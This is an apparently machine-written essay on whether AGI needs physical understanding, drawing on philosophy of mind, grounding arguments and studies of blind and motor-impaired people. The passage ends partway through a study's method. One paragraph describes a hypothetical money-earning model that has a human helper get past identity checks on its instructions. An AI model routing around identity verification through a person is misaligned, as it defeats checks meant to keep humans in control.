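# Does intelligence require human-level physical understanding, and how would dropping that requirement change AGI timelines?

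## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Researchers disagree about which tasks count, and particularly about whether physical ones do. The present debate centers on large language models, programs that respond to text with text. They have no bodies and are trained largely on writing from the internet. In *Language models are nearly AGIs but we don't notice it* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Philosophy Bear argued that such a program could be an AGI without seeing, hearing or touching anything. An essay in The Gradient, an AI magazine, argues that true AGI needs a physical understanding of the world because many problems are hard to convert into symbol manipulation.

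The usual definitions allow for both. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, but a system might qualify without doing them because the definition only requires "most" such work. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and conclude that it is already here. Whether that is right depends on which tasks count as cognitive. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the article on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected that motor control is a core human cognitive ability, so a mind without a body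 would fail the article's definition.

The answer can also have financial consequences. Microsoft's special access to OpenAI's technology depends partly on when OpenAI reaches AGI, and in October 2025 the two companies agreed that an expert panel would verify any announcement that it had done so.

### Two questions

Whether intelligence requires human-level physical understanding is a separate question from how much sooner to expect AGI if it doesn't. Dropping the requirement removes one large obstacle, but how much that changes the expected date depends on which other obstacles remain.

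If AGI requires several abilities, it arrives in the year machines acquire the last one. Let P be the year machines reach human-level physical understanding, and R the year they acquire all the other required abilities. If P is later than R, dropping the physical requirement brings AGI forward by P − R years. Otherwise, the date doesn't change. As a hypothetical example, if P is 2045 and R is 2035, dropping the requirement brings AGI forward by ten years. But if machines also need until 2045 to learn on the job as people do, R is 2045 and dropping the requirement makes no difference.

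There are several candidates for R. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists data efficiency (learning from a few examples) and hierarchical planning (breaking a long goal into smaller goals) among the missing abilities. Its examples come from older systems, and some of those gaps may seem smaller today. But a person who rejects the physical requirement can still expect AGI to take a long time because other abilities are missing.

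Physical understanding might be necessary for intelligence and still not delay AGI, if models learn enough of it from text and video while engineers are working on other problems. The abilities may also depend on one another. If a machine can't learn to plan well until it has handled objects, removing physical tasks from the test won't reduce the engineers' work, because the machine will still need physical understanding in order to plan.

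Changing the definition of AGI changes only the date on which people apply the term, not the year in which a machine first rewires a house. Giving a single date also assumes that AI systems progress along a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes this common picture, in which narrow AI ranks below people and AGI is roughly level with them. If a system can be far better than people at proofs and far worse at laundry, the year in which it matches them overall depends on how much weight someone gives to laundry.

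### Four meanings of "physical understanding"

People who disagree about physical understanding are often talking about different abilities. At least four go by that name.

One meaning of physical understanding is having concepts that connect to the world. Philosophers and AI researchers use the term "grounding" for the link between a symbol or internal state and the thing it is about. A child who hears "banana" and picks the right fruit out of a bowl has a grounded word. A program that has only processed text may write correct sentences about bananas, but people dispute whether its word is grounded.

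Intuitive physics consists of everyday expectations about how objects persist, fall, collide and support each other. Someone who pushes back a cup that is halfway over the edge of a table is using it, usually without thinking. People seem to learn some of it by experimenting. *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute, gives pushing an object to see if it falls as an example of how people learn from interacting with the world.

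Spatial reasoning means working out where things are in relation to each other and what happens when they move or turn, as when packing suitcases into the boot of a car. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) notes that people are excellent at navigating in two dimensions, clearly worse in three, and effectively unable to in four. So "human-level" spatial reasoning is a level that suits the way humans live, and a machine could fall short of it or exceed it.

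The last is skilled movement, such as carrying a full mug of tea upstairs without spilling it. Knowing what should happen doesn't help unless a person's muscles or a robot's motors respond in time.

A system can have some of these without the others. The software that makes crates tumble in a video game predicts falls and collisions well but has no concept of a crate. A factory robot may weld the same seam perfectly and keep welding when the car is missing. An octopus controls its eight arms independently, as Erika Johnson notes in the University of California's account of the article by Chen and colleagues, but it has no words to ground. The physicist Stephen Hawking, whom the article cites, worked for decades almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and he clearly still understood space and matter. He had moved normally as a child, though, so his case is much better evidence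 about whether a mind needs movement to keep its understanding than about whether it needs movement to gain it.

Philosophy Bear's follow-up essay of December 2022, *Verbal parity*, also gives a small example from language models. It cites an experiment in which GPT-2, an early language model, received the moves of chess games as text and kept track of where the pieces stood. GPT-2 therefore had some spatial knowledge without ever having seen a board, although a chessboard, with its 64 squares and exact rules, is much simpler than a kitchen.

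Much of the argument about dates depends on which of these abilities a writer means. If AGI must be able to carry the tea upstairs, its arrival depends on progress in robotics. If it needs only grounded concepts, this requirement may delay it only until someone finds a better training method, or not at all if Philosophy Bear's view of text is right.

### Skill at many tasks, or efficiency at learning new ones

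The word "intelligence" is no clearer. Chollet traces two views of it through the history of AI. The first is that intelligence is a collection of skills. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, defined AI in 1968 as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. The second is that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills. Chollet quotes a paraphrase of another founder, John McCarthy, which describes AI as being about machines doing tasks that they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for.

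Chess shows why the difference matters. In the 1970s, many people thought that chess required the full range of rational thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but researchers found that they had learned little beyond how to build a chess program. Chollet argues that we can infer general ability from a person's skill at chess, because nobody is born knowing the game and the person must have used general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same of a machine, which may have acquired its skill another way.

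Chollet says a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by giving a system enough priors or enough experience, without making it more intelligent. Priors are what a system already has before it starts to learn a task, such as evolved expectations about objects or structure that an engineer built in. Experience is the data and practice from which it learns. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet therefore proposes a formula that measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into new skills over a scope, which is the set of tasks chosen for judging its intelligence.

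Language models get most of their experience in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, usually from more text than any person could read, along with images, that developers collect from the internet. Chen and colleagues don't think needing this much data counts against the models. In a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, they point out that a chess master who needed ten years to learn plays just as well as one who needed a single year. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher commenting there, replied that the gap between a child learning to speak and a model reading billions of words is too wide for that comparison, and that the child must be doing something different in kind. The chess comparison answers the objection if intelligence means skill, but supports it if intelligence means efficient learning, because the slower master was the less efficient learner.

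These views differ on what it means to leave out the physical world. Someone who counts skills would remove physical tasks from the list, while someone who measures learning would also have to consider what each learner started with. Before reading her first book, a person has spent years handling objects and has whatever expectations about them evolution supplied. A language model has neither, though *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, suggests that it partly compensates by learning from a very large amount of text. Two systems might therefore get the same score on a written test but differ greatly in intelligence by Chollet's measure.

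Chollet also says that general intelligence is a matter of degree and always relative to a scope, and that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". If he is right, there is no correct answer to whether intelligence includes physical tasks. People can still say which scope they mean, and when machines will cover that scope is a question of fact.

### The argument for a text-only scope

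The most important scope here is digital, meaning every task whose inputs and outputs can all pass through a computer. Philosophy Bear argued for a narrower, text-only version. Part of the idea had appeared earlier. According to Philosophy Now's *What’s Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas asked in 2021 whether the successful teaching of deaf-blind children shows that language could be a basis for AI without a body. Philosophy Bear's argument, in which a modality is a kind of input or output such as text, images, sound or movement, runs roughly as follows.

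1. People who are completely deaf and blind, such as the author Helen Keller, are general intellects. General intelligence therefore can't require sight or hearing.
2. What matters about a task is its content, and the modality in which it arrives matters much less. A program that can't hear music may still analyse it from written notation.
3. The range of tasks that people can set and answer in text is vast, vast enough to deserve the word "general".
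4. So a system that can make a reasonable attempt at nearly all of those tasks is an AGI.

He applied this to an imaginary model, the "Great Palm", with the fluency of OpenAI's GPT-3 and the question-answering ability of Google's PaLM, and judged it very close to AGI. He cited as evidence PaLM's score of about 96% on the Winograd Schema test, which uses ambiguous pronouns to check common sense. His verdict concerned the models of 2022, which developers have long since replaced, so the argument can't depend on it.

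Philosophy Bear thought the Great Palm lacked one thing, continuous learning. Language models at the time had a short-term memory, the stretch of text they could process at once, and a long-term memory that stayed fixed after training. Continuous learning would let a model keep adding to its long-term memory as it read. He admitted this was a hard problem and he might have overlooked other gaps, but he expected it to take much less time than it had taken to reach GPT-3 and PaLM. One reader doubted that the ability was needed at all, since a person with amnesia probably remains generally intelligent. Another noted that some systems could already take in as much text at once as a fast typist produces in a day. Either way, the example supports the arithmetic of P and R, because Philosophy Bear had dropped the physical requirement altogether and still expected a wait for continuous learning.

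He also raised the most awkward objection to his own definition, which is that drawing the line at text may be arbitrary. A better definition might include Keller and exclude the Great Palm. Keller had touch, taste and smell, and he granted that she could find her way through a maze that the model could attempt only from a description. Requiring an AGI to be proficient in at least one sense also seemed arbitrary to him. He concluded that the question is a debate about definitions, and that text is general enough because the range of text tasks is so large.

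This reply is weaker than the rest of the essay, because a vast range of tasks can still leave out a whole kind of task. Whether text does so depends on whether content matters more than modality, which the essay in The Gradient denies. Philosophy Bear's *Verbal parity* makes a good case for pictures, since a sentence listing the colour of every pixel carries all the information in an image, though at impractical length. Catching a ball is harder to convert, because the written version is a problem about a curve, with time to think, and no longer requires the hand to close within half a second. A requirement for some contact with the world is also not obviously arbitrary if that contact is what gives words their meaning. Keller's case shows that the contact need not come through eyes or ears, but it can't show that a mind could do without any contact.

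Philosophy Bear wanted the text-only scope partly to help with forecasting. He complained that the AGI criteria on the forecasting site Metaculus required vision and, in the stricter version, robotics, which would exclude some disabled people and hide the progress that models had made. He proposed verbal parity instead, which a machine has if it can do better than 95% of English speakers at any task presented in English. He thought this would be easier to date than AGI but admitted that it was still far too vague to measure, and he asked readers for specific tasks that a prediction market could use. Verbal parity is a much more demanding standard than the "reasonable go" at nearly all text tasks that his other essay had accepted, so a forecaster who considers only text could give two quite different dates, depending on which threshold she used.

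## Philosophical arguments for and against a physical requirement

The claim that intelligence requires a body can mean three things. A body might be necessary for having intelligence, so that nothing could be intelligent without one, even if it once had one. It might be necessary for acquiring intelligence, so that a mind that developed in a body could lose it and stay intelligent. Or it might be necessary only for proving intelligence, because people would have too little reason to believe a machine was intelligent if it had never dealt with the physical world.

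AGI timelines depend partly on why a machine would need a body. If it needs one to have or acquire general intelligence, engineers must build a good robot, or at least a good simulation of one, before AGI can arrive. If it needs one only to prove its intelligence, AGI could arrive years before people agree that it has. Writers often argue for one of these claims and then conclude another.

### Symbols and what they are about

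Much of the case for a physical requirement goes back to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition sends her to more Chinese words, and she never reaches anything she understands. Harnad thought a computer program was in the same position:

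1. A program that only rearranges symbols according to their shapes has nothing that connects a symbol to the thing it is about.
2. Any meaning in its output therefore comes from the people who read it.
3. The symbols of a thinking system must mean something to the system itself.
4. So rearranging symbols isn't enough for thought, and some of the symbols need another kind of connection to the world.

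In a phrase that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes, Harnad called such borrowed meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

He also proposed a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes. A system first forms iconic representations, which preserve the pattern an object makes on its sensors. It then reduces them to categorical representations, which keep only the features that identify that kind of object. These ground a basic set of words, and the system can build the rest by combining them. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a sentence.

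Harnad's grounding requirement is much weaker than a requirement for a human body. The system needs sensors and a set of words tied to them, but it doesn't need hands. A language model that also takes in images might already qualify, so if Harnad is right, grounding need not delay AGI by much.

John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, doesn't support a physical requirement, although people often treat it as if it did. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. The answers look fluent from outside, but nobody in the room understands them. Adding cameras and microphones wouldn't produce understanding, because their signals would reach the person as more symbols, or "just more Chinese" in the words of *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025). If Searle is right, a robot that can cook dinner understands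 no more than a chatbot does, because his argument applies equally to computers with and without bodies.

Harnad's argument depends mostly on the idea that a symbol's link to the world must come through the system's own senses. It also had a narrower target than Searle's. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad was criticising symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules for handling symbols. Language models are neural networks, which represent words as long lists of numbers learned from how people use those words, so applying Harnad's problem to these models takes a further argument.

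### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to convey. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i) of expressions and intents, and understanding is the step from e to i.

1. Meaning relates linguistic form to something outside language.
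2. A language model's training data contains only form.
3. A system can't learn a relation from data about one side of it.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning, however much text it processes.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, typing messages to each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. It handles small talk well, but then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it falls back on "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say. When a bear chases A, who begs for help making a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus can't offer anything useful.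 Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The octopus has never seen a coconut, but it has also read only two people's messages. An octopus that had tapped every cable on Earth would have read plenty of advice about bears, so its failure to give such advice could come from too little text rather than from a lack of physical experience.

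Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on the form of language to fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Language models have since passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in written conversation. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take this as proof that a system can predict language very well without any grounding. The evidence is imperfect because developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which provide information beyond the form of language.

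The formal argument depends on how "meaning" is defined, so a fluent octopus wouldn't refute it. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the proof convincing under some mainstream definitions but not all. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that Bender and Koller's definition itself rules out understanding in systems that deal only with form. One alternative comes from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who separated a word's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), a text-trained model lacks meaning if meaning is reference alone, but arguably has some if meaning includes sense.

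Another reply accepts that meaning involves a relation to the outside world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus argument is most persuasive if only causal or informational links to the world can ground content. Structural correspondence might also ground it, if relations among a system's internal states match relations among things, the way a map's layout matches the land. Someone who read thousands of railway itineraries could draw the network without visiting a station. If text carries that much structure, its form contains information about the world, and the claim that models see "only form" is much less damaging than it sounds. Whether models build such maps is an empirical question. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) is more optimistic and holds that a language model could in principle come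 to master language much as a person does.

Bender and Koller argue that a model lacks contact with something beyond language, but that something need not be physical. They allow that communicative intents can concern abstract worlds, such as bank accounts, computer file systems and hypothetical situations. Contact with a file system would therefore count, so even if their argument is right, it doesn't show that understanding requires contact with the physical world.

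### Borrowed reference

A model might also get its connection to the world from the people who wrote its training text. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, gives the example of Barack Obama. People who know of Obama only from conversation or newspaper articles can still think about him, because his name reached them through a chain of speakers that began with him. A language model's use of "Obama" has the same origin, so if language models can refer to anything, there is no obvious reason they can't refer to Obama.

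Chalmers adds a variation on a well-known thought experiment. His version has two physically identical text-only thinkers, one on Earth and one on a planet where a different substance, XYZ, takes the place of water. They process the same sentences, but "water" refers to H₂O for one and to XYZ for the other, because the people around them live among different substances.

Harnad's reply is that this kind of borrowing is what "parasitic" means. A parrot's "Obama" also traces back to the man, but nobody thinks the parrot is talking about him. Borrowing works for a speaker who can already think, so the argument depends mostly on whether language models can think, and Chalmers says openly that he isn't arguing they do. His narrower point is still useful, because most people's knowledge of Napoleon, quarks and Antarctica is secondhand too, so secondhand contact can't by itself disqualify a thinker.

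### Problems that start in the physical world

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, starts from tasks. His 2025 essay, The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, argues as follows:

1. A true AGI must be general across all domains, including physical problems such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food.
2. Symbols can't fully represent many of those problems.
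3. Language models only manipulate symbols.
4. So language models alone won't become AGI.

Spiegel contrasts these tasks with the board game Othello. Unlike sweeping a floor, playing a whole game can be done with pen and paper, because the list of moves determines where every piece stands.

That example conflates representing a problem with carrying out the solution. A cleaner with both arms in plaster can't sweep a floor either, but she still knows how. Whether symbols can represent the task depends on what counts as a symbol. If symbols are words, Spiegel is probably right, since sweeping seems to involve more than people can put into words. But computers also process numbers, and a robot's cameras send numbers and its motors receive them. Ma and Narayanan cite the sampling theorem, which says that samples taken at a rate above 2B completely determine a signal with no frequency above B.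 People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles per second, so a CD's 44,100 samples per second are enough for any sound a person can hear.

A program that swept the floor by controlling a robot would therefore be manipulating symbols in this wider sense. Spiegel gives a good argument against relying on text but a weak one against computers. His own proposal is compatible with that, since he wants a single perception system for text, images and video, and a single action system for writing, handling objects and moving around.

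The argument depends mostly on its premise about generality. If AGI must be able to repair cars, a system that can't repair cars isn't an AGI, and showing this requires no theory of how minds work. Defining AGI as an AI that is at least as good as a person in every respect leads to a physical requirement even more directly. Such a definition would exclude an AI that ran a laboratory and published its discoveries but couldn't cook. People are free to define AGI this way, but "AGI requires physical skill" then only restates part of the definition. By contrast, Harnad's argument and the octopus thought experiment, if they succeed, count against a text-only system even when every task is digital.

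Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, offer arguments of both kinds. They accept that machines can have many individual abilities without bodies, but claim that AGI can't emerge without embodiment. One of their reasons is that general-purpose robots are probably the application most people want from AGI, so an AGI that couldn't run one would be less useful. They call this their clearest argument and "perhaps least interesting". Its conclusion follows by definition if AGI includes the ability to run robots. Otherwise, the argument is about what customers want.

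Their argument about planning is better. A general planner must know which plans are feasible, and in the physical world that depends on details such as headroom and how much weight a floor can bear. Abstract planning alone can't account for these details, so they conclude that the planner needs a body. Yet architects use drawings and load tables to plan floors that nobody has walked on. The planner does need the facts, but their conclusion also depends on the claim that a system can obtain or use them only through a body, and that claim needs defending.

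Tan and Jaiswal defend a physical requirement by arguing that language gives one interpretation of reality and leaves out most of the rest. For instance, "a room with toys on the floor" suggests a mess, and a fuller description soon becomes unwieldy and is still incomplete. They also argue that any explanation of why a particular banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately rests on other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without harm. But someone who is allergic to bananas can give the same explanation by relying on those people's experience. The example therefore shows only that somebody needed a body, which is compatible with Chalmers's view of borrowed reference.

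### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers also argues against the general premise behind the grounding arguments, that a being can think only if it has ever had the capacity to sense. He calls this the sense-thought thesis. His counterexample is a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or mental imagery. It resembles the floating man imagined by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. The man comes into existence fully formed in empty space, with his sight covered and his limbs apart, and still affirms that he exists.

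1. We can coherently conceive of a pure thinker, such as an AI that proves there are infinitely many primes and has never sensed anything.
2. What we can coherently conceive is possible, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. None of the proposed reasons is convincing.
4. So thinking doesn't require the capacity to sense.

Chalmers focuses mostly on those proposed reasons, which come from theories that concepts consist partly of sensory material, or that thought consists partly of relations to the environment, tools, the body or movement. Each theory has a weak version, about some thought, and a strong version, about all thought. Chalmers finds the weak versions much more plausible, but only a strong one would rule out pure thinkers. For example, fully grasping "red" may require having seen something red, but grasping "two" doesn't seem to require having seen anything.

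A critic can still deny that whatever is conceivable is possible. Scientists might discover that all thinking involves some hidden process that depends on the senses, in which case the imagined being would be doing something other than thinking. Chalmers calls this "schminking" and replies that an AI that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks. That is a good reply for the AGI debate, because an AI that produces a proof by schminking has still produced a proof.

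Chalmers distinguishes what is possible in principle from what is likely in practice. He thinks a human born with no working senses, including bodily ones, would very likely never learn to think, given ordinary biology and present medicine. AI developers aren't limited to human biology, but they need a training method that works, and knowing that a pure thinker (one that has never had senses) is possible doesn't give them one.

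Chalmers also concedes that a pure thinker would lack a good deal of physical understanding. It couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", or concepts of bodily action such as walking and dancing, and it couldn't know how to ride a bicycle. It could have a mathematical conception of space but arguably not the one that comes from perceiving space. Adding text would give it concepts of Obama, history and science but leave those gaps. He doesn't expect the gaps to matter much for written questions if the text spells out what images would have supplied. As evidence, he mentions that GPT-4 scored similarly on standard exams with and without image training. His argument therefore supports a digital scope, but a critic who thinks intelligence includes finding one's way around a kitchen can accept nearly all of it.

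In a February 2026 Nature article, Chen and colleagues use two thought experiments to argue that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence. In a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, they say people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They argue that requiring a body only of AI is therefore an anthropocentric bias.

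Commenters on the site weren't convinced. Will Conner, who describes himself as a novice, objected that we might call the alien intelligent without calling it *generally* intelligent. He also thought the charge of bias was unfair, because serious experts don't require a human body and many credit some molluscs with intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin said he would infer intelligence more readily from an alien's behaviour than from the same behaviour in a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. A brain in a vat presumably once had a body too. Like Hawking's case, these examples are better evidence that a mind can be intelligent without a body than that it can become intelligent without one.

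### Feedback from an environment

Conner suggested that critics who ask for a body are really asking for a system that receives feedback from an environment and responds to it adaptively. On this view, general intelligence requires that interaction, but bodies aren't special in themselves. A program that only answers questions falls short because it gets little or no feedback. This version of the requirement, which no longer includes anything physical, is probably the most defensible.

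Ma and Narayanan develop a similar idea in detail. They identify intelligence with four properties drawn from five published definitions, including Chollet's: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. Prediction doesn't require grounding, since language models are fluent without it. Motivation requires grounding because something must make one state of the world better than another. Understanding causes requires acting and observing what changes, and learning from experience requires a way to value outcomes and move towards better ones. All of this can happen in a digital environment with consistent rules. For example, programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through trial and error in software.

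They then imagine a language model on a server that must earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. It browses the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. It might sell code fixes or small programs, compare the returns and do more of whatever pays best. A human helper transfers money and gets past identity checks, but only on the model's instructions.

Such a system can meet the feedback condition, as an ordinary software agent does when it fixes a bug. The agent runs the program, reads the error message, edits the code and runs it again, and a different error leads to a different edit. The environment is real in the relevant sense because the program either works or crashes regardless of what the agent predicted.

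In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs or outputs. They take a program's meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, so this model has access only to form. An agent that can run Java can also observe the outputs a program produces from its inputs, which gives it part of what the octopus lacked. This shows that contact with something outside the text needn't be physical, although it doesn't give the agent the meaning of "coconut".

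The agent does less well under a stricter condition. Conner wanted a general intelligence to transfer knowledge across domains and form new goals in novel situations. Chen and colleagues concede that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task, but they deny that intelligence requires more. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) also object in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI* that large models are static, the same lack of continuous learning that Philosophy Bear pointed out.

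These are serious gaps, but a body wouldn't close them. If engineers put the same fixed model into a robot that waits for orders, it still wouldn't have goals of its own or change with experience. The stricter condition therefore belongs with the other missing abilities that determine R.

Paolo and colleagues count anything as embodied if it perceives its environment, interacts with it, learns from it and adapts. Their example is an intelligent router that manages traffic in a telecommunications network, and they expect that personal assistants based on language models could become embodied agents "within a symbolic realm". Under this definition, AGI could require embodiment and still be entirely digital. Tan and Jaiswal's definition also allows virtual environments, but it requires sensing and movement that mirror human experience.

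Critics object that a mind without a body would lack physical intuition. Ma and Narayanan answer that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, so an agent in a digital environment doesn't need that intuition. Like Spiegel's conclusion, this is true by definition, but the definition favours the other side. A chess program also masters its environment without being generally intelligent. Mastering a digital environment requires general intelligence only if that environment is rich enough, and the dispute is over whether the internet is.

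### Bodies as proof

Tan and Jaiswal also argue that because no accepted test for AGI exists, recognizing it depends on what persuades people. They think most discerning researchers won't be fully convinced until an AI has successfully operated a robot in live, uncontrolled conditions for an extended period. Such conditions are unpredictable and never repeat exactly, so a machine can't succeed by following a script.

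Some doubt about written tests is reasonable. Spiegel argues that fluent language is a good sign of general intelligence in people but a poor one in language models, which may produce it in a different way. He suggests that a model could learn that fridges don't fit inside apples as a very specific rule of grammar, without any idea of size. Maudlin went further at Daily Nous, noting that a large enough look-up table could handle any task done through a keyboard and still wouldn't be intelligent.

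But the look-up table is as much a problem for robots, since a table could in principle also list a motor command for every sequence of camera images. A physical trial is persuasive because nobody can prepare a machine for everything that will happen, and testers can get much the same benefit from digital tasks the machine has never seen. The article by Chen and colleagues is also evidence against the prediction, since it declared that AGI had arrived on the basis of conversation, expert-level problem solving and similar evidence, with no robot involved. The comments on the article show that plenty of people still disagree. Even if Tan and Jaiswal are right about what would persuade everyone else, that affects when people recognise AGI, not when it exists.

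### Bodies as a way to learn

The claim about acquiring intelligence is most naturally traced to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built walking robots that moved like insects and argued in 1991 that perception and action are the only components intelligence needs. In Ma and Narayanan's summary, he regarded internal models of the world and other computational machinery as optimisations that make intelligence tractable. People who build on his work to argue for a physical requirement say that every intelligence we know of grew out of perceiving and acting in the physical world and that abstract reasoning came later, so engineers should expect to follow the same order when they build machines.

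The argument's weak point is that it infers how anything must become intelligent from how animals did. All known intelligent beings also need food, yet few people consider eating a requirement for intelligence. Ma and Narayanan argue that survival is a hard, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and that a sufficiently complex digital goal could serve the same purpose. Brooks's two components don't settle whether intelligence has a physical requirement, because a software agent also perceives and acts.

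Paolo and colleagues cite a 1963 study of kittens by Richard Held and Alan Hein as experimental support. One kitten controlled the movement of a carousel while another could only watch, and both received the same visual input. The active kitten's vision developed normally, but the passive kitten's didn't. This is evidence that acting matters for learning, at least for vision in cats. However, the passive kitten also had a body but couldn't control what it saw, so the study supports the need for feedback at least as well as the need for a body.

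Ma and Narayanan reject the physical requirement in principle but concede that embodied experience may be the only tractable way to learn physical intuition. They say a system could also learn it from images, sound and other recordings, but extremely inefficiently. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodiment, because building a consistent and sufficiently complex digital environment is so difficult. If that were right, developers might need robots to reach even a purely digital AGI. This fits poorly with recent progress, though, because the systems that now prompt claims of AGI are language models, which learned mostly from text.

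## Evidence from people who lack a sense or the power to move

People who are blind, deaf or unable to move show what happens to human intelligence when some contact with the physical world is missing. Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking are the best-known examples, but both were exceptional, so group studies are better evidence of what is typical.

### Keller and Hawking

Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at about 19 months. By then she could walk and say a few words, and she recalled in her autobiography that she kept making a sound for "water" after losing the rest of her speech. She still had touch, taste, smell and proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. As a small child with no formal language, she asked for bread by miming cutting and buttering a slice. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived when Keller was six and began spelling words into her hand. The breakthrough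 came a few weeks later at a water pump, when Sullivan let water run over one of Keller's hands and spelled "water" into the other. Keller later took a degree at Radcliffe College and wrote several books.

Helen Keller's life supports the first step of Philosophy Bear's argument, that general intelligence doesn't require sight or hearing. But she didn't learn from words alone. Before she had language, she had goals and knew what bread and knives were for, and she learned her first words by connecting their spelling with what she was touching. In Harnad's terms, touch grounded her basic vocabulary, and she could build the rest from it. She had also seen and heard for 19 months, and nobody knows how much she retained from that time.

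Hawking was 21 when doctors diagnosed motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles but mostly spares the senses. He had already taken a physics degree at Oxford and begun research at Cambridge. He was using a wheelchair by 1974, when he published his best-known result, that black holes give off radiation. He lost his speech in 1985, and in his last years he controlled a computer by twitching a muscle in his cheek. Throughout, he could see, hear and feel. A machine that has never moved is more like people who could never move normally than like someone who fell ill at 21.

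### People with severe motor impairments from early life

Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, and children with the more severe forms never walk. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues compared 96 children and teenagers who had the disease with 45 unaffected siblings and 59 other healthy children. On a test of reasoning about abstract patterns, those with the disease scored at least as well as the others. The sample included milder cases, and even severely affected children can usually move a little, so the study can't show how a completely motionless child would develop. But it is evidence against the idea that children's ability to reason is limited by how well they can crawl, walk and handle things.

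Understanding language doesn't require the ability to speak either. In 1962, Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had learned to understand English even though a congenital condition prevented him from learning to speak. This is a single case, and the boy could hear.

In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested a more specific claim, held by some psychologists, that people understand an action by covertly simulating it with their own motor system. If so, someone born without arms should have trouble interpreting other people's arm movements. In eight experiments, five people born with missing or severely shortened arms recognised, predicted and remembered arm and hand movements about as well as people with typical arms, despite some variation. They had watched other people's hands all their lives, so they could have learned about these movements by sight instead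 of by making them.

### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow without understanding colour, and might take "yellow" to mean the flower's texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested how much people know about things they have never seen. They compared 20 people born blind with 20 sighted people of similar age and education, and used another 35 sighted people, tested online, as a reference group. The blind participants read animal names in Braille and the sighted participants in print. Everyone ranked the animals by size and height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

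The two groups agreed on a great deal. For example, 15 of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted participants judged elephants bigger than rhinos. Finer distinctions were harder, and only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows.

The obvious explanation is that blind people remember what sighted people tell them. If so, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe. To test this, Kim and her colleagues asked participants to label their piles and measured how consistently the sighted group described each feature. Their measure, Simpson's Diversity Index, is the chance that two labels picked at random are the same:

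D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the total number of labels people gave, counting repeats, and nᵢ is the number of times they gave label i. If three people call a pile "white" and a fourth calls it "pale", D is (3 × 2) / (4 × 3), or 0.5.

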